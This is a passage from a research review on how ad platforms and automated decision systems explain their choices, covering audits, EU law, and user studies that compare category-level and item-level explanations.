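| Instagram | 99.6% | The advertiser in 56% of cases, Meta's inferences in 33% |
| X | 76.8% | The advertiser in 89% of cases, X's own systems in none |
| YouTube | 1.1% | Nobody in 84% of cases, Google's systems in 11% |

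The high scores for Facebook and Instagram don't necessarily mean that their explanations are specific or complete. "You have interacted with posts about household goods" counts as precise because it names a topic, although it doesn't identify a single post. The measure also ignores omissions, so an explanation that gives only an exact age range gets the top score, even if age had little to do with the ad.

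For YouTube, the team tested whether explanations left out a known influence. It set up four new user profiles with different privacy settings and made 60 searches, such as "Rent a car". Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles after the same searches. For the profile with personalised ads and search history switched on, the explanations listed search terms as a reason. For the other three, they listed only the time of day and the user's general location. The searches probably triggered the ads in all four cases, though the team couldn't see the advertisers' settings.

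Platforms must also publish searchable records of their ads, and these sometimes contradict the explanations shown to users. X told one user that an ad was based on an interest in "luxury", while the public record for the ad listed luxury cruises, Louis Vuitton and Gucci. This looks like ordinary grouping of narrow features under a broad one. X told another user that an ad was based on an interest in data centres, but the record listed laptops and desktop computers. "Data centres" is harder to defend as a summary of those.

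Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube ad and selected only a location, France, but left Google's automatic optimisation on. Google's public record also listed demographic information and "contextual signals", and attributed both to the advertiser, even though the researchers had selected neither.

ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States in February 2026, and *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries* (Kitson, 2026) reported the ads' expansion to Europe that August. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of a conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone who asks about recipes might see an ad for meal kits. A panel headed "What shapes the ads you see" lists these sources of data, but only in general terms.

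According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, users can select "About this ad" to learn why they are seeing an ad, and can view the topics OpenAI uses to make ads more relevant. Advertisers can supply "context hints" that help the system choose where to show an ad. OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so the choice of ads there should depend mostly on the current chat.

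A topic such as "recipes" is a faithful reason if the system matches ads to topics, but only a summary if the system responds to finer details of the conversation. Auditors could investigate this with the method from 2018. They would buy ads with known context hints, hold conversations that fit some of the hints, and compare the ads that appeared with the reasons given in "About this ad".

### Main parameters: the Digital Services Act

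The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 26 requires online platforms to give users "meaningful information" about "the main parameters used to determine the recipient" of each ad. Users must be able to access this information directly from the ad. An introductory note to the law adds that explanations should cover the main criteria used for profiling and any way to change them.

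A category clearly meets this standard if the advertiser selected it and it largely determined who saw the ad. If an advertiser chose only "interested in fashion", then fashion is the main parameter of audience selection. The answer is less clear when a ranking model picks users based on thousands of individual events. No single event may count as a main parameter, so a platform can argue that an accurate summary is the best available answer. The summary would still have to describe what the model responded to, and a label added afterwards might not.

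The requirement about changing the criteria offers a more practical test. If fashion is a main parameter, switching it off should noticeably change the ads. In Castleman and Korolova's study, Facebook's "See less" setting failed such a test.

Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that reasons such as "based on your activity" probably do not satisfy Article 26, because a reasonable user cannot understand or contest them. This is their interpretation of the law, and a court might accept less detail.

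The best-known enforcement has concerned other advertising rules in the Act. In 2024, after questions from the European Commission, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target EU users by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to, because membership could reveal sensitive facts such as religion or political opinions. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for shortcomings in its public record of ads. Neither case settles how detailed an individual explanation must be.

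Some of these rules will apply to ChatGPT from the end of December, because the Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Article 39, which requires public ad records, explicitly covers search engines. Article 26 refers only to online platforms, so the designation alone may not oblige OpenAI to explain each ad.

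### Procedures actually applied: the 2025 ruling

A stricter standard applies to automated decisions with serious consequences. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in this position have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

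The Court suggested that a company could tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be concise enough.

A full list of 50,000 websites and their weights would fail because nobody could understand it. A category could pass only if it reflects how the system reached its result. "Your visits to gambling sites lowered your credit score" would be acceptable in this respect if the whole category, not just one site in it, had lowered the score.

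The ruling rarely applies to ordinary ads, because the right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. EU data-protection authorities say in their guidance that an ad for a mainstream online fashion shop, for example, usually has no such effect. An ad for high-interest loans aimed at people in financial trouble might have one.

### The case for short reasons, and the case against

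Platforms have real difficulty explaining why a user sees an ad. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, three Meta engineers who described their explanation system in 2023, reported that ad models make connections between activity and ads that people don't find intuitive. Meta also chains several models together, and the system has only one or two seconds to produce an explanation while the user looks at the ad. A complete list of all 247 attributes would be nearly useless to users, and Andreou and colleagues accept that an account of the whole process would overwhelm them.

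Broad reasons can also protect privacy. A list of visited sites is risky on a phone that other people can see, and a public ad record must not contain personal data. Castleman and Korolova add that automatic audience selection may let platforms collect less data, although it currently leaves users with weaker controls and less faithful explanations.

The third defence is that a detailed explanation could reveal trade secrets to competitors. But a company can name the three pages that changed a decision without publishing its formula. In the Austrian case, the Court also ruled that trade secrets don't automatically block explanations. A company that relies on them must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

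Information overload justifies a short first answer, but it doesn't justify withholding the rest from people who ask. Instagram already shows the advertiser's choices after a further click, and a platform could do the same with the pages or visits behind a category. Overload also doesn't explain why the one reason displayed should be the most common, since a rarer one such as "debt relief" takes about as little reading as "music".

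Platforms also have an interest in which reason they show. Andreou and colleagues cite an experiment in which people asking to skip the queue at a copying machine succeeded almost as often with an empty reason as with a real one. A platform may therefore gain trust from an explanation that contains almost no information, while a revealing one could drive users or advertisers away.

Selling ads beside explanations could make this conflict worse. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) imagine a market for such ads in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*. A rejected job applicant might learn that knowing the programming language Python would have led to an interview, and see an ad for a Python course beside that reason. The revenue might lead more companies to offer explanations.

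But the company would also earn more from some reasons than from others, and since it can often choose among several true explanations, it could be tempted to give the most profitable one. Greene and colleagues warn of "spam explanations", which include unnecessary features because advertisers will pay to appear beside them. The market is a proposal they explored in simulations on credit data, not an existing practice.

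### What an outside audit cannot see

Auditors who run test campaigns know how their own ads were targeted, but not how other advertisers' ads were. When Benzaamia and colleagues found that an explanation disagreed with a public record, they knew at least one was incomplete or wrong, but often couldn't tell which. Agreement wouldn't have proved much about the accuracy of either, since the platform writes both.

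Matching remains the largest gap in these audits because outsiders don't see the competing bids, the relevance scores or the ads that lost. If a user interested in fashion sees a fashion ad, the ranking model may have used that interest, a single visit to a shoe shop or the behaviour of similar users. Any of the three would produce the same ad with the same explanation.

Even when a platform gives auditors access, they may check the wrong thing. The Digital Services Act bans ads that target people by profiling them with sensitive data. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that KPMG's audit of TikTok tested for this by checking whether the moderation system automatically blocked ads containing forbidden keywords. Such a test can catch an ad that openly mentions an illness, but not a model that infers the illness from harmless-looking videos and then shows the user an ad for vitamins.

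A platform could test its own explanations much more directly. For a user whose explanation cites fashion, it could remove the fashion-related activity from the model's input and rerun the auction with the same bids. If the same ad still won, that activity wasn't needed to produce the result.

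## Surveys and experiments: which level people prefer and which they understand

A platform could test whether "you like fashion" was the real reason for an ad by rerunning its auction without the user's fashion-related activity. Finding out whether the user wanted that explanation or learned anything from it takes studies with people. In most of these studies, researchers ask people what they prefer, which is easier to measure than what they understand.

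### Choosing between two explanations

Ramon and colleagues compared the two levels directly in a survey of consumer preferences. They used choice-based conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people choose between pairs of products that differ in several properties at once. From many such choices, the researcher works out how much each property matters to them.

Here the products were explanations that differed in format, length and level. The format was a counterfactual, an importance ranking of only the features that favoured the decision, or an importance ranking that also included those that counted against it. Each explanation contained three or six features, which were either individual items, such as the site "fashionata.com", or categories, such as "fashion".

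In the first study, 216 Americans answered six questions about ads and six about refused loans. The study reports the results as part-worths, which measure how much a property adds to an explanation's appeal. The part-worths for each property sum to zero.

| Property | Ads | Refused loans |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.437 | +0.131 |
| Ranking of features in favour | +0.765 | −0.030 |
| Ranking of features for and against | −0.328 | −0.101 |
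| Three features | −0.324 | −0.461 |
| Six features | +0.324 | +0.461 |
| Individual features | −0.174 | +0.340 |
| Categories | +0.174 | −0.340 |

People preferred categories for ads and individual features for loans. To see how strong these preferences are, add up the part-worths of each explanation to get its total appeal, U, and put the totals into the formula that the analysis assumes:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

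For two ad explanations that differ only in level, the gap is 0.174 − (−0.174) = 0.348, so an average respondent would choose the one that uses categories about 59% of the time. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the true figure could be from 52% to 64%. For refused loans the gap is 0.680, so the respondent would choose the explanation that uses individual features about 66% of the time.

For ads, the format mattered much more than the level. An average respondent would choose a ranking of features in favour of the decision over a counterfactual 77% of the time. One question compared a ranking of six individual sites with a counterfactual that used three categories. The part-worths imply that 82% would pick the ranking. People preferred categories to individual sites, but the ranking's format and length outweighed that preference. If the ranking had used categories and the counterfactual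 had used individual sites, 90% would have picked the ranking. For loans, the differences between formats were not significant, and the level mattered more.

The preference for six features over three also matters because researchers often treat shorter explanations as more comprehensible. Ramon and colleagues tested no explanations with more than six features, so the survey doesn't show at what length people would find an explanation too long.

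The second study asked 960 people about loans only. Each saw one of four situations, in which a lender had either granted or refused a laptop loan or a mortgage. People preferred individual features in all four situations, and more strongly than in the first study. The part-worths were between 0.483 and 0.661, which implies that people would choose individual features 72% to 79% of the time.

Counterfactuals were clearly unpopular when the lender had granted the loan, but about as popular as the rankings when it had refused. This makes sense, since someone who has just got a mortgage has little use for knowing what would have led the lender to refuse it.

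The respondents also took the cognitive reflection test, which has three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The obvious answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who did well on the test more strongly preferred individual features in loan explanations. Scores had no clear relation to their preferences for ad explanations.

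### Why ads and loans might differ

Ramon and colleagues had predicted this pattern from construal level theory, a theory in psychology that people think about some things in general terms and others in concrete detail, and respond better to messages that match. They also cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that general ads work better early in a purchase and specific ones later. An online ad usually reaches people before they have decided to buy anything, while a loan decision comes after they have applied. Categories should therefore suit explanations of ads, and individual features should suit explanations of loan decisions.

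The prediction came true, but ads and loans differ in many other ways. The second study ruled out two rival explanations, that people wanted detail only because the lender had refused them or because a lot of money was at stake. Others remain, as Ramon and colleagues acknowledge. One is privacy. A list of sites reminds users that somebody recorded their visits, while a category like "fashion" doesn't. Loan applicants already know that the lender has examined their data. Another is that an applicant may want to dispute or correct a particular item, while someone who sees an unwanted ad can ignore it.

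A better test of the theory would stay within advertising and vary only the stage of the purchase. It could compare explanations of a shoe ad before people start looking for shoes and after they have put a pair in their shopping basket.

The respondents also judged invented cases on behalf of someone else. One question described a consumer called Vero and asked which explanation they would prefer if they were her. Ramon and colleagues argue that the answers still reflect people's own tastes, because people tend to assume that others share them. But reading that Vero visited "fashionata.com" differs from reading a list of the sites you visited last night. If privacy drives the preference for categories, the survey may underestimate that preference.

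The survey is also limited because it matched each site to its own category, so no category stood for more than one site. It therefore didn't test the main attraction of a category in practice, which is that it can replace 20 sites. The explanations also had no model behind them, so neither was more faithful than the other, and people could not prefer one for being more faithful.

### Explanations of ads that people had really seen

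*What Twitter Knows* (Wei, Stamos and colleagues, 2020) used people's own data instead of invented cases. 231 Twitter users downloaded their advertising records and uploaded them to the study. The researchers then wrote explanations in six styles, each for a different ad that Twitter had recently shown the user, and 193 people rated all six.

| Style of explanation | Share who found it useful |
|---|---|
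| Vague text with no targeting information | 31% |
| Modelled on Facebook's | 41% |
| Modelled on Twitter's | 49% |
| Detailed text | 64% |
| Detailed visual | 71% |
| "Creepy" | 79% |

The "creepy" version listed the targeting criteria along with the user's device, browser and IP address, and said "you are" where other versions said "you may". It made 77% of people more concerned about their privacy, compared with 35% for Twitter's version. Yet 69% wanted explanations like it for all their ads, while only 40% wanted explanations like Twitter's.

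This result need not contradict the conjoint result, because the two studies varied different things. Twitter's version usually mentioned only an interest and a location. The detailed versions added other kinds of targeting, such as lists of customers that advertisers had uploaded. They were more complete but not necessarily lower-level, since a long list of broad categories would also have counted as detailed. The ratings therefore fit Ramon's finding that people prefer six features to three, but they don't establish which level people prefer.

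The written answers come closer to conflicting with Ramon's results. When Wei and colleagues asked people for their ideal explanation, 47% wanted to see the specific actions, such as a tweet or a click, or the demographic facts that had led to the ad. They may have wanted more detail than Ramon's respondents because the data were their own, or because they had just spent much of a half-hour survey reading about how advertisers had targeted them. The researchers had also picked the ads with the most targeting criteria, which probably needed more explanation than most ads.

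Other answers in the same study favoured broad categories. Twitter let advertisers target people by keyword, conversation topic or interest, which are much the same information at three levels of detail. The participants' records contained 25,745 different keywords, 2,113 topics and 206 interests. Of the people asked about targeting by interest, 69% thought it was fair, and people were significantly less likely to think so about targeting by topic or keyword. But these answers are about the targeting itself. Someone who objects to an advertiser using their exact words may still want to know which words it used.

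Specific reasons also let people notice mistakes that general ones hide. When asked in general, only 25% of people objected to ads based on events, such as the Women's World Cup. When they saw an event that Twitter had actually linked to them, 65% didn't want ads based on it, and 54% said it didn't describe them accurately. Across all types of targeting, people were much more willing to see ads based on a specific label if they thought it was accurate (a correlation of 0.73). A company could therefore make its explanations more popular by keeping them vague, even if it left inaccurate labels uncorrected.

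### When people want an explanation at all

*When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?* (Lee, Logas and colleagues) followed 60 people for four weeks with a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw. Up to six times a day, the extension asked whether they wanted to know why a particular ad had targeted them. They said yes for 30% of 4,251 ads.

Surprise was the best predictor of whether people wanted an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of how unexpected the ad was multiplied the odds by about 3.3, and each extra point for creepiness by about 1.6. People were also more likely to want explanations for ads about dating or medical services than for clothing ads, but these differences were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for people's feelings about the ads. People's preferences about a fashion ad may therefore be weak evidence of their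 preferences about the ads that worry them most.

In interviews with 36 of the participants, many said they wanted to check a theory. One had talked about tacos and then seen an ad for them on a computer never used to search for tacos. This participant wanted to know how the information had got there. Another wondered whether Google was passing information from Gmail to YouTube. Others wanted to find and delete the data behind an ad. The explanation "You are interested in Mexican food" would not answer any of these questions. A list of visited sites might do better, but only if it also showed who had recorded the visits.

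Lee and colleagues' results suggest that people care about where the data came from, which the choices in the conjoint study left out. The results don't contradict that study, because Lee and colleagues didn't compare levels of detail.

For the other 70% of the ads, people wanted no explanation, often because they thought they already knew the reason, didn't care about the ad, or felt that knowing would change nothing. One participant said companies would go on collecting the data anyway. An explanation at either level is of little use to someone like that unless it also gives them some control.

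### Writing explanations for other viewers

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Zilbershtein, Barile and colleagues, 2024) let people compose explanations instead of choosing between ready-made ones. Of the 864 participants, a third wrote an explanation, another third revised those explanations, and the rest rated the results. Half played viewers of a video platform and half played advertisers. All of them worked with invented viewers and saw no ads.

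The writers and revisers could choose from nine facts about the viewer, such as age group, favourite genres and hours watched per day, and they selected about 3.5 on average. (The paper gives averages of 1.9 and 1.8 for the two roles, but its totals show that it swapped the averages and the standard deviations.) They chose the type of content and the genres most often and gender least often. Revisers deleted 46% of the mentions of a viewer's gender and never added one.

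In their comments, people generally said they preferred explanations without details about the data behind the targeting, but their ratings were more mixed. They expected the viewer to be more satisfied when the explanation named the type of content or the genre, and even more satisfied when it named both, as in "action series". They gave low ratings to an explanation that said only that the ad "relates to your content preferences as a user". But they rated a long one that mentioned the viewer's genres, phone and viewing hours as highly as some that were much less specific.

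A genre is a category, so this partly supports Ramon's result for ads. People seem to like a category specific enough to recognise themselves in. But Zilbershtein and colleagues didn't offer the titles of programmes the viewer had watched, so nobody could choose "because you watched these three thrillers" over "because you like thrillers". Their raters, like Ramon's respondents, had to guess how satisfied somebody else would be.

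### Reasons that put people off

Companies have their own interest in this question because the reason given for an ad can change how people respond to it. Kim, Barasz and John (2019) tested this with online experiments in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*. In one, which had 449 paid participants according to The Intercept (2018), those who learned that the advertiser had tracked them across other websites were about 24% less likely to be interested in buying or in visiting the advertiser. In a similar experiment, people were 17% less interested in buying if the ad was based on information the company had "inferred" about them than if they had supplied the information themselves or received no reason.

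Kim and colleagues argue that transparency backfires when it reveals that information has moved in ways people find unacceptable. By this account, the source of the data matters more than the level of the explanation. A list of sites visited elsewhere reveals tracking. An interest category such as "you like fashion" is usually inferred, but people can't tell that from the wording. A company selling shoes therefore has a reason to show the category, whether or not its model used one. In the conjoint study of ads, people may also have liked the categories partly because the categories concealed the tracking.

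### Readable words that people misunderstand

These preferences don't show that people understood the explanations. Newer studies often rely on ratings too. In 2025, for example, Manderlier and colleagues used ratings to evaluate their explanations of recommendations. Hoyle and Boyd-Graber's test that year was stricter because people had to use a group to sort new texts.

People can misunderstand an explanation even when it uses ordinary words. Before explaining Twitter's terms for its kinds of targeting, Wei and colleagues asked people in the Twitter study to define some of them. Of those asked about "interest", 93% defined it correctly. But 97% of the definitions of "behavior" were wrong or only partly right, because people didn't realise that it can draw on what they do offline. Almost everyone who reads an explanation that says "based on your behaviour" may therefore get the wrong idea.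 Even "language" misled 29%, including one person who thought it meant ads written in the style of the user's generation.

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) met the same problem among professionals. Their paper, *Sibyl*, describes a year of work with 19 child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county, who decide whether a report of possible abuse needs investigation. The screeners had five to ten minutes per case and a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from 461 features. The team built five ways of explaining the score and tested them with 13 screeners and 12 people without that expertise. It concluded that a list of how much each feature had raised or lowered the score was the most useful.

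Even so, the features caused most of the remaining confusion and distrust. Some had awkward wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others were clear but seemed to make no sense. One screener saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had significantly lowered the risk score, and couldn't imagine why that would protect a child. The model was already a simple regression, so a simpler model would not have helped.

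Zytek and colleagues turned these lessons into a list of properties that make a feature interpretable. The table shows how five of these properties apply to a typical category feature, "12% of the sites you visit are fashion sites".

| Property | Meaning | Does the example have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | It uses no codes that the reader doesn't know. | Yes |
| Understandable | It refers to something real that the reader can reason about. | Yes |
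| Meaningful | The reader has grounds to think it is related to the outcome. | Yes for a fashion ad, probably not for a loan |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it back to the raw data. | Only if the company lists the sites |
| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate it. | Only if the company also publishes its mapping |

By these standards, grouping makes a feature easier to read but harder to trace. This mattered to six hospital clinicians who used a model to predict complications after heart surgery. They found a patient's average heart rate less useful than the full recording it came from, which they knew how to read. For online courses, by contrast, Zytek and colleagues found that summaries such as "participation" were the most useful features, as long as people could see what went into them.

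The list comes from five projects, and the team didn't test whether features with these properties lead to better decisions. Of 106 papers that Zytek and colleagues reviewed, only one quantified the interpretability of its features through a user study. The study's 35 participants had to calculate each feature's value from its definition.

### Predicting what a system will do

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested how well 127 people understood a simulated app by asking them to predict its decisions. The app judged whether a person had drunk too much to drive, based on five features. Gender and stomach fullness (full or empty) had two values each, while weight, units of alcohol and drinking time were numbers.

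In the training phase, participants predicted the app's decision for 40 people and saw the right answer each time. One group also saw counterfactuals, such as that John would have been within the limit if he had drunk three units of alcohol instead of four. A second group saw causal explanations ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the decision. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations. Each question specified which feature to consider.

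People were more accurate on the two-valued features than on the numbers, and only their accuracy on the two-valued features improved between the phases. This suggests coarse values are easier to learn from, much as "infant" or "teenager" may be easier to use than an exact age. However, the study didn't test the effect of grouping numbers, because the app itself received those two features as two-valued. To test that, Warren and colleagues would have had to give the app exact weights and show people only "light" or "heavy". People also improved by about the same amount whatever explanation they had seen, so the improvement came from practice with the features.

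The explanations themselves helped only a little. The counterfactual group answered 63.6% of the questions correctly and the control group 59.0%, a difference of fewer than two answers in 40. The group that saw causes got 61.4%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

The two groups learned about the same amount but rated their explanations quite differently. The counterfactual group's average satisfaction was 27.8, against 22.8 for the group that saw causes, and it also trusted the app more. Ramon's part-worths may therefore be a poor guide to understanding. A format's popularity can also depend on what it is compared with. For ads, counterfactuals did badly against rankings of several features, but here they were compared with a single sentence that repeated a number people could already see.

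### How many concepts people can use

Categories reduce the number of features, but there can still be too many. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that the named concepts in explanations of an image classifier depend heavily on the example photos. They also tested how many concepts people can handle. Each of their 125 participants saw ten photos. For each photo, the participants ticked the concepts that were present, and a program used their ticks to score four kinds of scene. The participants then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted.

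| Explanation | Concepts in the photo that people recognised | Median time per photo | Predictions that match the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example photos, no concepts | (no such task) | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

In the rows with concepts, each prediction is the scene that scored highest given the concepts a person ticked. Longer lists of concepts took more time and didn't improve the predictions. People seem to have hurried through the longer lists, since the time per concept fell from about 2.2 seconds with eight concepts to 1.4 seconds with 32. Guessing would match the classifier 25% of the time, so people learned something from the concepts, but hardly more than others learned from ten example photos with no explanation in words.

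The researchers then asked people to choose an explanation length, and told them what share of the classifier's predictions each length would explain correctly, so they could weigh comprehensibility against fidelity. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by eight (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Some people said they would take whichever option was most correct, while others looked for the point where extra concepts stopped adding much.

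A fifth of the participants wanted 32 concepts, but people who had to work with that many missed more than 40% of the concepts in each photo. Participants in the conjoint study tolerated six features, but that result needs the same caution, because people who want a longer explanation can't necessarily use it. People may do better with explanations that use website categories, because a program has already counted the visits and they don't have to spot anything in a picture.

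### Measuring understanding and fidelity together

None of these studies measured both understanding and fidelity at both levels on a real model. Ramaswamy's came closest, because it used a real classifier and tested people's predictions. But it showed only photos for which the explanation, applied correctly, gave the classifier's answer, so it could not test the main risk with categories, which is that people will be misled by an explanation that is easy to follow but wrong.

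A little arithmetic shows why the two need measuring together. Let F be the fidelity of a set of rules for a yes-or-no decision, and let c be the share of cases in which people apply the rules correctly. People predict the model's decision when they apply rules that are right, or when they misapply rules that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, their accuracy is

accuracy = F × c + (1 − F) × (1 − c)

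In the benchmark's Facebook data, rules about individual pages had a fidelity of 75.08%, and rules about data-driven groups had a fidelity of 81.73%. If people applied both kinds of rules without mistakes, their accuracy would be almost seven points higher with the group rules. But if they misapplied the group rules one time in ten and made no mistakes with the page rules, their accuracy would be about 75% with either kind.

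Mistakes at that rate are plausible. Anyone can check whether a person likes the magazine *Flair*, but checking whether more than 11% of someone's Likes are about interior design requires sorting and counting all of them. Even when the company does the counting and states a percentage, readers would still interpret the group by its name. Someone who sees the label "Cooking" has no reason to include a zoo's page, even if the algorithm did.
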